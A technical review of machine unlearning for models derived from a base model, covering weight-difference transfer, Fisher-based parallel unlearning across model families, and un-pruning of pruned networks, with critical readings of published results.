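# Removing deleted data from distilled, pruned and re-architected descendants of a model

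## Derived models and why a weight difference from the base may not apply

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* contains the examples on which the model must keep performing. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the aim in similar terms. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. For large models, this takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so most research is on editing the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, of the already trained model.

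Some deletion requests arise under privacy law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, on listed grounds, to have whoever controls their personal data erase it without undue delay. A developer might respond by using unlearning to remove the data's influence from the *base model*, the one first trained on the data. The same developer may be running a dozen *descendants* made from that base, such as versions fine-tuned for particular customers, a small version for phones, or a version rebuilt in another architecture. Descendants inherit much of what the base learned, and editing the base doesn't change them, so any of them may still contain the information removed from it.

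### The weight difference

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually leaves the shape of the network unchanged. This allows a deletion from the base model to be applied to the fine-tuned model with little computation. Subtracting the base model's original weights from its weights after unlearning, entry by entry, gives the *weight difference*. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's weights may remove the deleted data's influence from that model too.

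Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, where they called the weight difference a *task vector*. If θ_pre is a model's weights before a training step and θ_ft is its weights after, the task vector is τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Applying it to other weights θ gives θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ is a scaling number that they set on held-out data. To make a model forget something, they fine-tuned it on that thing, then subtracted the task vector instead of adding it. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, counts this subtraction as a form of machine unlearning.

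Subtracting the weight difference worked well in the cases tested. On the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, it reduced average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. On the language model GPT-2 Large, it reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. But each edit was applied to the same model that had produced the difference, which is the easiest case.

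To apply a weight difference to another model, the weight matrices must have equal shapes, and entries in the same position must play the same role. For example, if an entry in the base helps to recall someone's address, the corresponding entry in the descendant must do so too. A known match of this kind is called a *weight correspondence*. Software stops with an error when the shapes differ, but when the roles differ, the addition completes without an error and damages the model. Ilharco and colleagues restricted their method to models of one architecture, and in all their experiments the models also shared one pre-trained starting point.

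### A network with two hidden units

For example, a tiny network with two hidden units could store two facts, A and B. It should output 1 when the input is a stored fact and 0 otherwise. In the base model, unit 1 switches on for A and unit 2 for B, and each passes its signal to the output with weight 1.

Now a developer uses *distillation* on this base, which means training another model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the base, the teacher. The student correctly learns to output 1 for both facts, but its unit 1 happens to respond to B and its unit 2 to A.

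To delete A, the developer sets the base's first output weight to 0. The weight difference is (−1, 0) for the output weights and zero elsewhere. The table shows what happens when that difference is applied to the student.

| Model | Unit 1 responds to | Unit 2 responds to | Output weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A | B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Base after deleting A | A | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
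| Student | B | A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Student plus the base's difference | B | A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Student plus the difference in swapped order | B | A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The student has lost B, which it should have kept, and still retains A. If the developer had known about the swap, they could have reordered the difference to (0, −1), which would have removed A and kept B, as the last row shows. But no test of the student's outputs could have revealed the swap, because both orders compute the same function.

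The units in a full-scale model can also be reordered without changing its output. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes this for an ordinary feed-forward layer with weights W and biases b, followed by a layer with weights V. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders units. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's output exactly the same, because Pᵀ undoes P. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent for the gated feed-forward layers of Llama-type models.

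Their paper also explains why a student should not be expected to learn its hidden units in the same order as its teacher. Standard random initialisation treats all hidden units alike, and with common training algorithms such as SGD and Adam, shuffling the units before training yields the same trained network with its units shuffled in the same way. So even a student that learned exactly the teacher's *h* units would have only a one in *h*! (*h* factorial) chance of learning them in the same order. That chance is one half for two units and effectively zero for the thousands of units in one layer of a language model.

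An identical architecture does not help either. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset with the same recipe, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens of text, their statistics for shared ancestry were distributed much as they would be by chance. As the toy example would suggest, Rinaldi and colleagues found that transferring a weight difference between same-shape models with different pre-training lowered accuracy on image tasks. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) likewise found no gain from padding a difference to fit a wider model.

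The toy example simplifies the problem by giving the student an exact counterpart for each of the base's units, so a correct reordering exists. A real student may spread fact A over many units that are also used for other things, and then there may be no unit-for-unit match.

### What survives in each kind of descendant

A student trained from its own random weights is the extreme case. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* that distillation needs no correspondence between the parameters of teacher and student, which is why it works between models of different sizes. After distillation, the student's parameters still don't correspond to the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues even classify such a student as independent of its teacher, although everything it learned may have come from the teacher's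 outputs.

*Structured pruning* preserves more of the correspondence with the base model's weights. It removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, so the weight matrices shrink. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) uses a typical method, which runs sample data through the model, scores each component's importance and removes the lowest-ranked components. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) lists four dimensions a developer can reduce, namely the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the width of the feed-forward layers, and the hidden dimension shared across the model. Reducing the hidden dimension changes every linear layer, but a developer who recorded which parts were kept knows which entry in the base model each remaining weight came from, and could in principle cut the weight difference down to the same rows, columns and layers.

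Someone without that list has to reconstruct it. Zhu and colleagues did so for Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta reported having pruned from Llama 3.1-8B. They traced the smaller model's blocks to blocks of the larger one. Pruning had narrowed the first feed-forward layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the remaining units appear to come from across the original range. Cropping the base's difference to its first 8,192 rows would therefore match the wrong units, much as in the toy example. Further training is another obstacle. The Minitron recipe that *Bielik-Minitron-7B* follows uses distillation after pruning to recover lost performance, which moves the remaining weights away from their old values.

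*Upcycling* makes a model larger. It turns a dense model, in which every weight helps process every input, into a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each piece of text to a few of several parallel feed-forward "experts". In *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022), each expert starts as an identical copy of the dense model's feed-forward layer. The method copies the attention layers, embeddings and remaining feed-forward layers unchanged, gives the router random starting weights, and then continues training. *OLMoE* (2024) lists MiniCPM, Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mixtral among the models built this way.

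Immediately after copying, every weight except the router's has an exact counterpart in the base. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) observes that the expert layer's output then equals the dense layer's output whatever the router does, since all experts are the same. Adding the base's weight difference to every expert and to the copied layers around them at that point should therefore give exactly the model one would get by upcycling the unlearned base. This is a deduction from the construction, and it holds only until training resumes.

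How far the experts drift from the original layer depends on the training. *DeRS* (2025) writes each trained expert as W_i = W_base + Δ_i, the original weights plus that expert's own change, and finds that the experts remain extremely similar to the original layer. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) measured the drift on a 2-billion-parameter model by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity stayed close to 1 under ordinary settings and fell to 0.6–0.7 when the developers reset the learning rate to a high value. Some recipes deliberately alter the copies before training starts. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), each entry of a routed expert's weight matrices has a 0.55 probability of being replaced by a randomly drawn value, while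 one shared expert stays an intact copy.

| Descendant | Shape relative to the base | What still corresponds | What adding the base's difference would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Same | Every entry, somewhat moved by training | Nothing more |
| Model after structured pruning | Smaller | A subset of entries, known from the pruning record | The same cuts, made to the difference |
| Upcycled mixture-of-experts model | Several experts in place of one feed-forward layer | Copies that drift; nothing for the router | The difference, added to each expert |
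| Student distilled from random weights | Any | Nothing known | A match that may not exist |

Whether a derived model shares coordinates with its base is thus a matter of degree, which can't be determined from the model's label. Zhu and colleagues list distilgpt2 as non-independent of gpt2, although its name marks it as a distilled student. Their test supports this, with a value around 10⁻⁶³. By their definition of independence, distilgpt2's starting weights cannot have been a fresh random draw. They also found that the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous-7B likely shares its embedding layer and some attention matrices with Mistral-7B, despite their different architectures.

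Evidence that two models are related does not show that a weight difference will work. A tiny p-value is evidence only of common ancestry. High cosine similarity is also weak evidence that the difference will work. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* notes that the chat version of Llama 2 has a similarity close to 1 with plain Llama 2. If chat training can leave the similarity that high, so could changes large enough to spoil a deletion.

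### Rerunning, regenerating and transferring

Three routes remain for descendants on which plain addition fails.

*Rerunning* means applying unlearning to each descendant separately, as though it were a base model. The usual objective has one term that pushes the model away from the forget set and another that holds it to the retain set. *Spectral Unlearning* describes two common versions. Negative preference optimization compares the model with an earlier copy of itself, because without this comparison the forget term can grow without limit and wreck the model. Representation misdirection steers the internal activations of forget examples towards a chosen vector while keeping those of retain examples in place. Neither version needs any correspondence with the base. However, rerunning needs the forget data, which someone has asked to have removed, and fresh tuning for each descendant. Tang,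 Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, warn that with some methods a single extra pass over the data can take a model from forgetting too little to collapsing. They are promoting a rival method, but older figures from Ilharco and colleagues support this concern. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget data, cut the control accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 75.5% to 16.3%.

*Regenerating* means discarding the descendant and distilling a new one from a teacher that has already unlearned the deleted data. Again, the models' weights need not correspond, since only outputs pass from teacher to student. This requires a full distillation run for each descendant, plus a repeat of any fine-tuning the old student had received. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) tries to reduce this work by splitting the student into separately trained parts and saving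 checkpoints, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. The new student's starting weights also matter, because a network can match a clean teacher's outputs while retaining knowledge it held before distillation.

To *transfer* a change is to reproduce its effect in the descendant rather than copy the weight difference. One records how the edit shifts the base's activations or outputs on sample inputs, then looks for a change to the descendant's weights that produces the same shift. THESEUS and ARIADNE, the methods in two 2026 papers by Rinaldi and colleagues, align the activations of two models with a rotation-like map and compute the target's update directly, with no further training. They are quick and, in their default versions, need no labelled data. But the main experiments in both papers transfer a skill that a model gained by fine-tuning. A deletion is also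 a weight update, so the same methods should be applicable, but this doesn't show that the forgetting would transfer fully. An update that reproduces only part of a new skill is still useful, while a partial deletion may not be.

### Three standards of success

The most common standard is based on the model's behaviour. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, a survey by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), divides it into three fractions. Accuracy is the share of known forget-set outputs that the model no longer produces under any prompt. Generalizability is the same share for related outputs outside the forget set. Locality is the share of retain examples on which the model gives the same answer as before unlearning, right or wrong. Testers can't try every prompt, so a good score means only that they did not find the knowledge.

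Resistance to relearning is a harder standard to meet. In a *relearning test*, an evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forget data and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. If the model relearns it much faster than a model that never saw the data could learn it, the weights still held some of it. This matters most for descendants released for download, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them.

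The strictest standard is equivalence to a *retrained reference*, or oracle, which is a model trained from the start without the forget set. Tang and colleagues compare their unlearned models with such a reference, partly through membership-inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Building the reference for a descendant requires retraining the base without the forget set and then repeating the distillation, pruning or upcycling on the result.

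By this standard, a lower score on the forget set is not always better. A model that never saw one person's records may still answer some questions about that person correctly by generalising from everyone else's, so unlearning that reduces the score on those questions to zero overshoots the target. Tang and colleagues distinguish removing a class, topic or behaviour from removing individual records, which they evaluate with a separate reference and metrics. Their method searches for activation directions particular to the forget set, and a few randomly chosen records may have none. A single person's erasure request can resemble those few records much more than it resembles the image classes and toxic comments on which Ilharco and colleagues showed that subtracting weights works.

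## Updating a family of derived models from one parameter-importance map

A developer who deletes data from a base model has to find every descendant that inherited it and change each one. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats these two tasks as one problem. Its method, Fisher Inheritance Unlearning (FIUn), starts at the model where the forget data entered the family and measures how much each weight there matters to that data. It then uses these measurements, an importance map, to shrink weights in all the descendants at the same time.

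### Finding the affected models

Liu and colleagues represent the family as a graph in which each node is a model and each arrow points from a model to one derived from it. The arrows never form a loop, since no model can be its own ancestor. The graph can describe transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, and incremental learning, which keeps training the same model as new data arrive. It can also describe federated learning, where many clients train copies of a shared model and a server combines their updates.

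When a deletion request comes in, a breadth-first search of the graph looks for "discovery nodes", the first models that clearly recognise the forget data. Those models and all their descendants need an update.

Updating derived models in order of descent is slow because each child has to wait for its parent. A model that descends from the same ancestor by both a short path and a long one may need several updates. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to retraining and to SISA, which splits the training data so that a deletion affects only some of the parts. FIUn avoids the wait because each update needs only the parameter-importance maps from the discovery nodes and the descendant's own map.

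The search works however a descendant was built, but the update has restrictions. Liu and colleagues mention distillation to fit limited hardware as one reason such families exist, and a distilled student could be a node like any other, provided someone recorded which model was its teacher.

### The importance map and the rescaling rule

The measure of importance is *Fisher information*, which is roughly how strongly a small change in a weight affects the probability that the model assigns to the data. The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store, so in practice researchers keep only the diagonal, with one number per weight. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives that number as the average, over a dataset, of the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the weight.

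FIUn needs two such maps. For a discovery model *i* with last-layer weights wᵢ and forget data D̂ᵢ, the unlearning map is

F̂ᵢ = E[gᵢ gᵢᵀ], where gᵢ = ∂ ln p(D̂ᵢ | wᵢ) / ∂wᵢ

For every affected model *j*, including the descendants, the model map has the same form but uses that model's own training data Dⱼ:

Fⱼ = E[gⱼ gⱼᵀ], where gⱼ = ∂ ln p(Dⱼ | wⱼ) / ∂wⱼ

Both use only the last layer, which keeps the computation small.

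A descendant may have several discovery models among its ancestors, each with part of the forget data. In one of the paper's examples, two ancestors had learned label 1 and a third had learned label 2, and the descendant must forget both. Liu and colleagues merge the ancestors' maps by taking the largest value at each position:

F̂ⱼᴹ = maximum, entry by entry, of the unlearning maps F̂ from all discovery models upstream of *j*

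The last step compares the merged map with the descendant's own, one weight at a time. For weight number *l*:

- if F̂ⱼᴹ(l) / Fⱼ(l) > γ, the new weight is min(τ · Fⱼ(l) / F̂ⱼᴹ(l), η) × the old weight;
- otherwise the weight stays as it was.

Here γ is the threshold for selecting a weight, τ scales the shrinkage, and η is an upper limit on the multiplier. Liu and colleagues set γ = 1, τ = 1 and η = 0.1 throughout. The table applies these settings to three invented weights.

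| Importance to the forget set | Importance to the model's own training data | Ratio | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 (no change) |
| 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.05 |

So a weight just below the threshold keeps its full value, and one just above it loses 90%.

Liu and colleagues adapted the rule from *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), a method for a single model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* describes that method as comparing a weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set. FIUn replaces the retain set with all the training data. This makes little difference on a single model, because the average over all the data lies between the averages over the forget set and the retain set. A ratio of forget-set importance to all-data importance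 above 1 therefore still means that the weight matters more to the forget set. But in a descendant, the two importance maps come from different models, and the ratio has that meaning only if weight number *l* has the same function in both.

When the models do correspond, the owner of a descendant needs the unlearning map but not the forget data, whereas rerunning an unlearning objective would require handing those data over. The owner still needs the descendant's own labelled training data, or a map made from them earlier. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, point out that Fisher importance is computed from the loss and that labelled data may not be available. Their alternative measures how sensitive the size of the model's output is to each weight, which needs no labels. This could matter for a student trained on its teacher's outputs for unlabelled examples,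 but FIUn does not include this change.

### Results on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), using AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet161 networks. They built model families in four training settings: federated, incremental, transfer and distributed data-parallel, where each of several machines trains on part of the data. They then made each family forget whole classes and measured accuracy on the training images of the forgotten and retained classes.

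When the request covered one class, accuracy on that class fell to 0% in every model. The headline figure of 94.53% for the retained classes is the average for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 alone. Averaging the published results for each network over all four settings gives a wider range.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Average accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 0% | 94.5% |
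| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0% | 93.5% |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet161 | 0% | 79.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 0% | 98.6% |

Liu and colleagues report average accuracy of 1.07% on the forgotten classes and 84.77% on the retained ones for requests covering two to ten classes. Nearly all the incomplete forgetting occurred when requests covered ten classes. The worst case was AlexNet in the transfer setting, where the base model and both descendants still recognised 20.28% of the forgotten images. *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same paper under a later title, repeats the headline figures in its November 2025 revision.

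Some losses were much larger than the averages. When DenseNet161 unlearned ten TinyImageNet classes in the transfer setting, one descendant's accuracy on the retained classes fell from 89.34% to 36.91%, whereas retraining it without those ten classes gave 92.03%. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the size of the last layer, which has 4.3 times as many parameters in DenseNet161 as in ResNet18.

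Size can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also grew from parent to child within one architecture. In the incremental setting, again with DenseNet161 and ten forgotten classes, accuracy on the retained classes was 85.95% in the first model and 54.61% and 45.46% in the two descendants shown. This may be because a map made on the first model fits later models less well as training changes their weights. However, ResNet18 stayed above 97% in the same test, and in separate experiments on deeper families, Liu and colleagues found that performance did not depend on family depth.

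They also compared merged maps with unmerged ones. With 15 forgotten classes in the federated setting, merged maps performed 88.54% better on average for AlexNet and DenseNet161, and about the same for ResNet18. Across families whose members had different classes to forget, they report average scores of 5.62% on forgotten classes and 89.72% on retained ones. The 5.62% average is hard to reconcile with their detailed results for those families, where no model scores above 0.12% on the forgotten classes.

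### What the 99% time saving compares

Liu and colleagues compared FIUn with four alternatives:

- retraining each model in order of descent, without the forgotten classes;
- fine-tuning the existing model on the remaining data;
- gradient ascent on the forget set;
- distilling the original model into a student, using only the remaining data.

FIUn had the best gap between accuracy on retained data and accuracy on forgotten data. The times below are the cumulative seconds taken to forget one CIFAR-100 class in the federated setting, up to the last of the three models tested.

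| Method | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 294.32 | 247.60 |
| Retraining | 89.62 | 90.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.26 | 3.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| FIUn | 0.13 | 0.99 |

The method takes about 99% less time than retraining or distillation. Compared with fine-tuning, it takes 88% less time for AlexNet and 43% less for ResNet18, but for the first ResNet18 model in the family the times are close, at 0.68 seconds for the method and 0.74 for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues leave the model maps out of their estimate of the computation required, reasoning that a developer can make them during training. A developer who didn't would have to run each descendant's training data through that model again.

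### Descendants whose weights do not line up

Every tested descendant had the same architecture as its parent, either AlexNet, ResNet18 or DenseNet161. The experiments included distillation only as a competing unlearning method, and none used a teacher's importance map to remove data from a distilled student.

A map from one of the three networks could not have been applied to another, because their last layers differ in size, by the factor of 4.3 already mentioned and by 7.9 between AlexNet and ResNet18. An entry-by-entry comparison between them is therefore undefined. Likewise, merging two maps by taking the larger value at each position makes sense only if both ancestors use that position for the same thing.

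FIUn can cut the wrong weight even when the base and student have the same shape, as the two-unit network from the previous section shows. In the base, fact A depends on the first output weight, so the importance map for A might be (1, 0). In the student, fact B depends on that weight. If the student's own map is (0.5, 0.5), the ratios are 2 and 0, and the rule cuts the first weight to a tenth. The student's output for B drops to 0.1, while its output for A stays at 1. Adding the weight difference fails in the same way, because both methods match weights by position.

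Removing a whole class from a classifier is a partial exception. The classifier's last layer is a grid with one row per label and one column per internal feature. A teacher and student with the same labels have the same row order, even if their features are unrelated. In an ordinary classifier, the forgotten class's images give the highest importance to that class's row. The rule would therefore shrink much of that row regardless of column order, and a student with an equally wide last layer might well have 0% accuracy on the class. But a developer could get the same effect without a map by switching off the label.

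The 0% results may also show only that the last layer no longer predicts the forgotten class. FIUn freezes every earlier layer, so an image of that class produces exactly the same features in those layers before and after the update. The earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the forget set, and someone with the weights could probably restore the class by retraining the last layer on a few examples. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and time, neither of which would reveal this. A model retrained without the forget set also scores 0% on the class, but its earlier layers never learned from that data.

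Liu and colleagues tried extending the update to earlier layers, with maps covering the last four layers, the last seven and the whole network. With 15 classes to forget, results worsened as they added layers. They take this as support for using only the last layer. This is discouraging for deletion, because any remaining information would be in the earlier layers.

The experiments also do not show how well FIUn removes knowledge that a model has only inherited, as when a student model learns about the forget data solely through its teacher's outputs. For the retraining benchmark, Liu and colleagues removed the forgotten classes from each model's own dataset, which implies that the descendants had trained on those classes directly.

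Removing personal records is even further from what Liu and colleagues tested. They suggest that adjusting γ, τ and η would let FIUn forget individual samples, but all their experiments removed whole classes. One person's photographs are spread over many labels, so the last layer has no row specific to them that could be shrunk. In a language model, the rows of the last layer correspond to words or parts of words, so shrinking the rows for someone's address would also suppress those words in every other sentence.

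Restricting the update to the last layer makes it easier to apply to some restructured models. Upcycling and removing whole layers need not change the size of the output layer, so the base model's map would fit such a descendant, at least until further training moved the weights. Pruning the hidden dimension would change that size, and the owner would have to cut the map to match. These are inferences from the method's construction. Even where the map fits, the update would leave the experts and the surviving inner layers unchanged.

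## Pruned models, where deleted data also shaped which weights survive

Pruning discards part of a network and can remove some of the deleted data with it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off every attention head in GPT-2-XL that a language benchmark showed to be unnecessary, which left 471 of 1,200. Given the first 32 tokens, the model could continue 5,540 training passages word for word before pruning and 473 afterwards. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) also found that heavier pruning left less memorised text. But the remaining 473 passages are still a problem if one contains an address that someone asked to have erased, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or random sampling might recover more.

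A pruned copy therefore needs its own deletion, and changing its weights may not be enough. The developer chose which weights to keep by examining a model trained on the forget set. If the forget set affected that choice, changing only the surviving weights does not undo the effect.

### How far the pattern depends on the deleted data

*Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero and leaves every matrix the same shape. Its pattern is a *mask*, a grid with a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each pruned one. Structured pruning changes the shapes of matrices, and its pattern is a list of the surviving parts, such as neurons or channels.

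Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on a full dataset and again with 5% of the data deleted. They then pruned both models to 60% *sparsity*, meaning 60% of the weights were zero. The positions of the pruned weights in the two models overlapped by only about 58%. The channels removed by structured pruning also differed. The researchers conclude that what is pruned depends on the training data, and that people have a right to withdraw their data's influence on the pruning.

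If 58% is the share of one model's pruned positions that the other model also pruned, it is about what chance would produce, because two random selections of 60% of the weights overlap by 60% on average. Deleting one image in twenty would then have changed the pattern almost completely, which seems too large an effect to come from the content of those images. Training is sensitive to small disturbances, so two runs on the same data in a different order might give patterns just as dissimilar. The comparison did not include such a pair of runs, so it shows that the pattern is unstable but not that it holds information about the deleted images.

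### The un-pruning procedure

Ordinary unlearning can't change the mask, because pruned weights stay frozen at zero. Xiao and colleagues propose *un-pruning*, which temporarily restores them:

1. Give every pruned weight a non-zero value, either a random one or the one it had before training began.
2. Run any existing unlearning algorithm on the full network.
3. Return the largest *p*% of the pruned weights to the network and set the others back to zero.
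4. Repeat these steps *T* times.
5. Prune the smallest weights until the model is back at its original sparsity.

For example, with a starting sparsity of 60%, *p* = 5 and *T* = 4, sparsity falls to 40% before the last step returns it to 60%. A weight that survived only because of the forget set should shrink in step 2 and be pruned in step 5. The first step is necessary because most unlearning algorithms leave a zero weight at zero. Restoring the original starting values worked better than using random ones, but someone who downloaded a pruned model is unlikely to have the original values.

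The structured version restores whole channels, filters or layers, ranked by the criterion the developer used to prune them. If the developer has physically removed those parts, the network must first be expanded back to its original shape. The procedure does not cover pruning methods that train extra parameters to decide what to remove.

### The error bound

Xiao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of un-pruning:

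error = O(η² · t · ‖M ⊙ Θ‖₂ · λ(M))

Here η is the unlearning step size, t is the number of steps, M ⊙ Θ is the set of surviving weights, and λ(M) is the larger of 1 and the maximum curvature of the loss on the forget set. The derivation treats unlearning as a series of gradient steps on the forget set, approximates the loss with a second-order expansion, and replaces the hard pruning cut-off with a smooth random function. The actual procedure uses a hard cut-off and allows other kinds of unlearning algorithms, so the bound is only a rough guide to its behaviour. The bound also concerns only the values of weights, so a small error would not guarantee that the right weights survive or that nobody could recover the forget set.

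As support, they compare the weights of each un-pruned model with those of a retrained reference pruned to the same sparsity. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.

| Model | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no un-pruning | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruned with Fisher | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |
| Un-pruned with Certified Unlearning | 16.49 | 19.32 | 19.08 |
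| Un-pruned with SCRUB | 19.04 | 19.57 | 21.54 |
| Un-pruned with SFRon | 19.03 | 19.60 | 21.59 |
| Un-pruned with gradient ascent | 19.05 | 19.66 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruned with WoodFisher | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |

Xiao and colleagues note that the divergence mostly rises with sparsity, and take this as confirmation of the bound. But fewer surviving weights have a smaller total size, so the bound should get tighter with sparsity unless the curvature grows. The original model's divergence also rises with sparsity, even though that model was not un-pruned. Four of the six algorithms in the table left the model about as far from the reference as before, and the WoodFisher figures are identical to the original model's.

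### Other results, and the case against membership inference

Xiao and colleagues experimented with ResNet-18, AlexNet and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and ImageNet. They deleted random images, 10% of the data according to their main text and 20% according to their appendix. They report that un-pruned models came closer to the reference than the original did, in both pruning pattern and accuracy on the deleted images, and that structured patterns were easier to match than unstructured ones.

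The largest tests measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights that survive in both divided by the number that survive in either. ResNet-18 on ImageNet scored 84% at 19% sparsity, where random masks would score about 68%. The vision transformer scored 46% at 41% sparsity, where random masks would score about 42%, so its mask was barely closer to the reference than a random one.

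Un-pruning is faster than retraining and pruning again. At 60% sparsity, it took between 48 and 1,778 seconds depending on the algorithm, compared with 12,217 seconds for retraining and pruning. WoodFisher was the fastest algorithm and the only one with no measurable effect on the divergence. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from a pruned ResNet-18. Un-pruning after a 20% deletion modestly lowered the reconstructions' similarity to real images, from 0.44 to 0.38.

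They had also planned to use membership inference, but rejected it. Their attacks learn to separate training images from test images using measures such as the model's confidence. When they varied the ratio of training to test images by up to 5%, the attacks based on four of the five measures could give any result from 0 to 1. The fifth attack, based on whether the model classified an image correctly, was close to guessing, and its result jumped to 0 or 1 once the ratio crossed a threshold.

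This is a good reason to distrust those scores. The attacks probably had almost no useful signal. A classifier with no signal does best by always predicting the larger group, so a few extra images can reverse its answer. If so, the result shows that these attacks were weak, and a stronger one might still detect the deleted images.

The overlap measure offered in its place has a different weakness. If retraining twice on the same data gives two different masks, there is no single correct mask to match. A model could then have low overlap with the reference mask but retain nothing from the forget set, or have high overlap and still retain deleted information in its weights.

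### Unlearning before or after pruning

Tai, Zheng and Yeh (*PruneForget*, 2026) ran a more direct comparison on structurally pruned image models, using the same kind of reference, retrained and then pruned. They removed half the channels in each layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and a fifth of those in a Swin Transformer for TinyImageNet. The table gives the accuracy gap from the reference in percentage points, averaged over the deleted, retained and test images.

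| Procedure | CIFAR-10, 10% deleted | CIFAR-10, 50% deleted | TinyImageNet, 10% deleted | TinyImageNet, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune without unlearning | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Prune, then unlearn | 6.70 | 3.19 | 4.24 | 3.51 |
| Unlearn, then prune | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Un-pruning | 1.14 | 1.91 | 4.94 | 4.89 |
| PruneForget | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

PruneForget scores each group of weights by how strongly it affects the model's behaviour on the forget set relative to the retain set. It pushes high-scoring groups towards zero, makes them more likely to be pruned, and continues unlearning during the final fine-tuning. Because it starts from the unpruned model, it produces a new pruned copy rather than repairing an existing one.

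A developer who already has a pruned copy can either unlearn that copy (rerunning) or unlearn the base model and prune it again (regenerating). Regenerating came much closer to the reference in all four tests, but it takes longer. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data deleted, pruning alone took 984 seconds and pruning followed by unlearning took 1,141, so unlearning the existing copy would add about 157 seconds. Regenerating would take the full 1,152 seconds measured for unlearning and then pruning.

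However, pruning without any unlearning also did well, and on TinyImageNet it did slightly better than unlearning first. In the tests that deleted a whole class, the model pruned without unlearning misclassified every image of that class, which makes sense only if the training before and after pruning used retained data alone. That training seems to cause much of the forgetting, at least as measured by accuracy, which would explain why pruning without unlearning did well. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of forgetting when the deleted images are random, since even the reference classified most of them correctly. None of these gaps shows how quickly the pruned model could relearn the deleted images.

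### Tests on language models

An earlier paper, *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), proposed to "prune first, then unlearn", and found that sparsity brought approximate unlearning closer to full retraining. Its method kept the pruning mask fixed, an omission that un-pruning addresses. Tai and colleagues' results also count against pruning first, at least when pruning removes whole channels.

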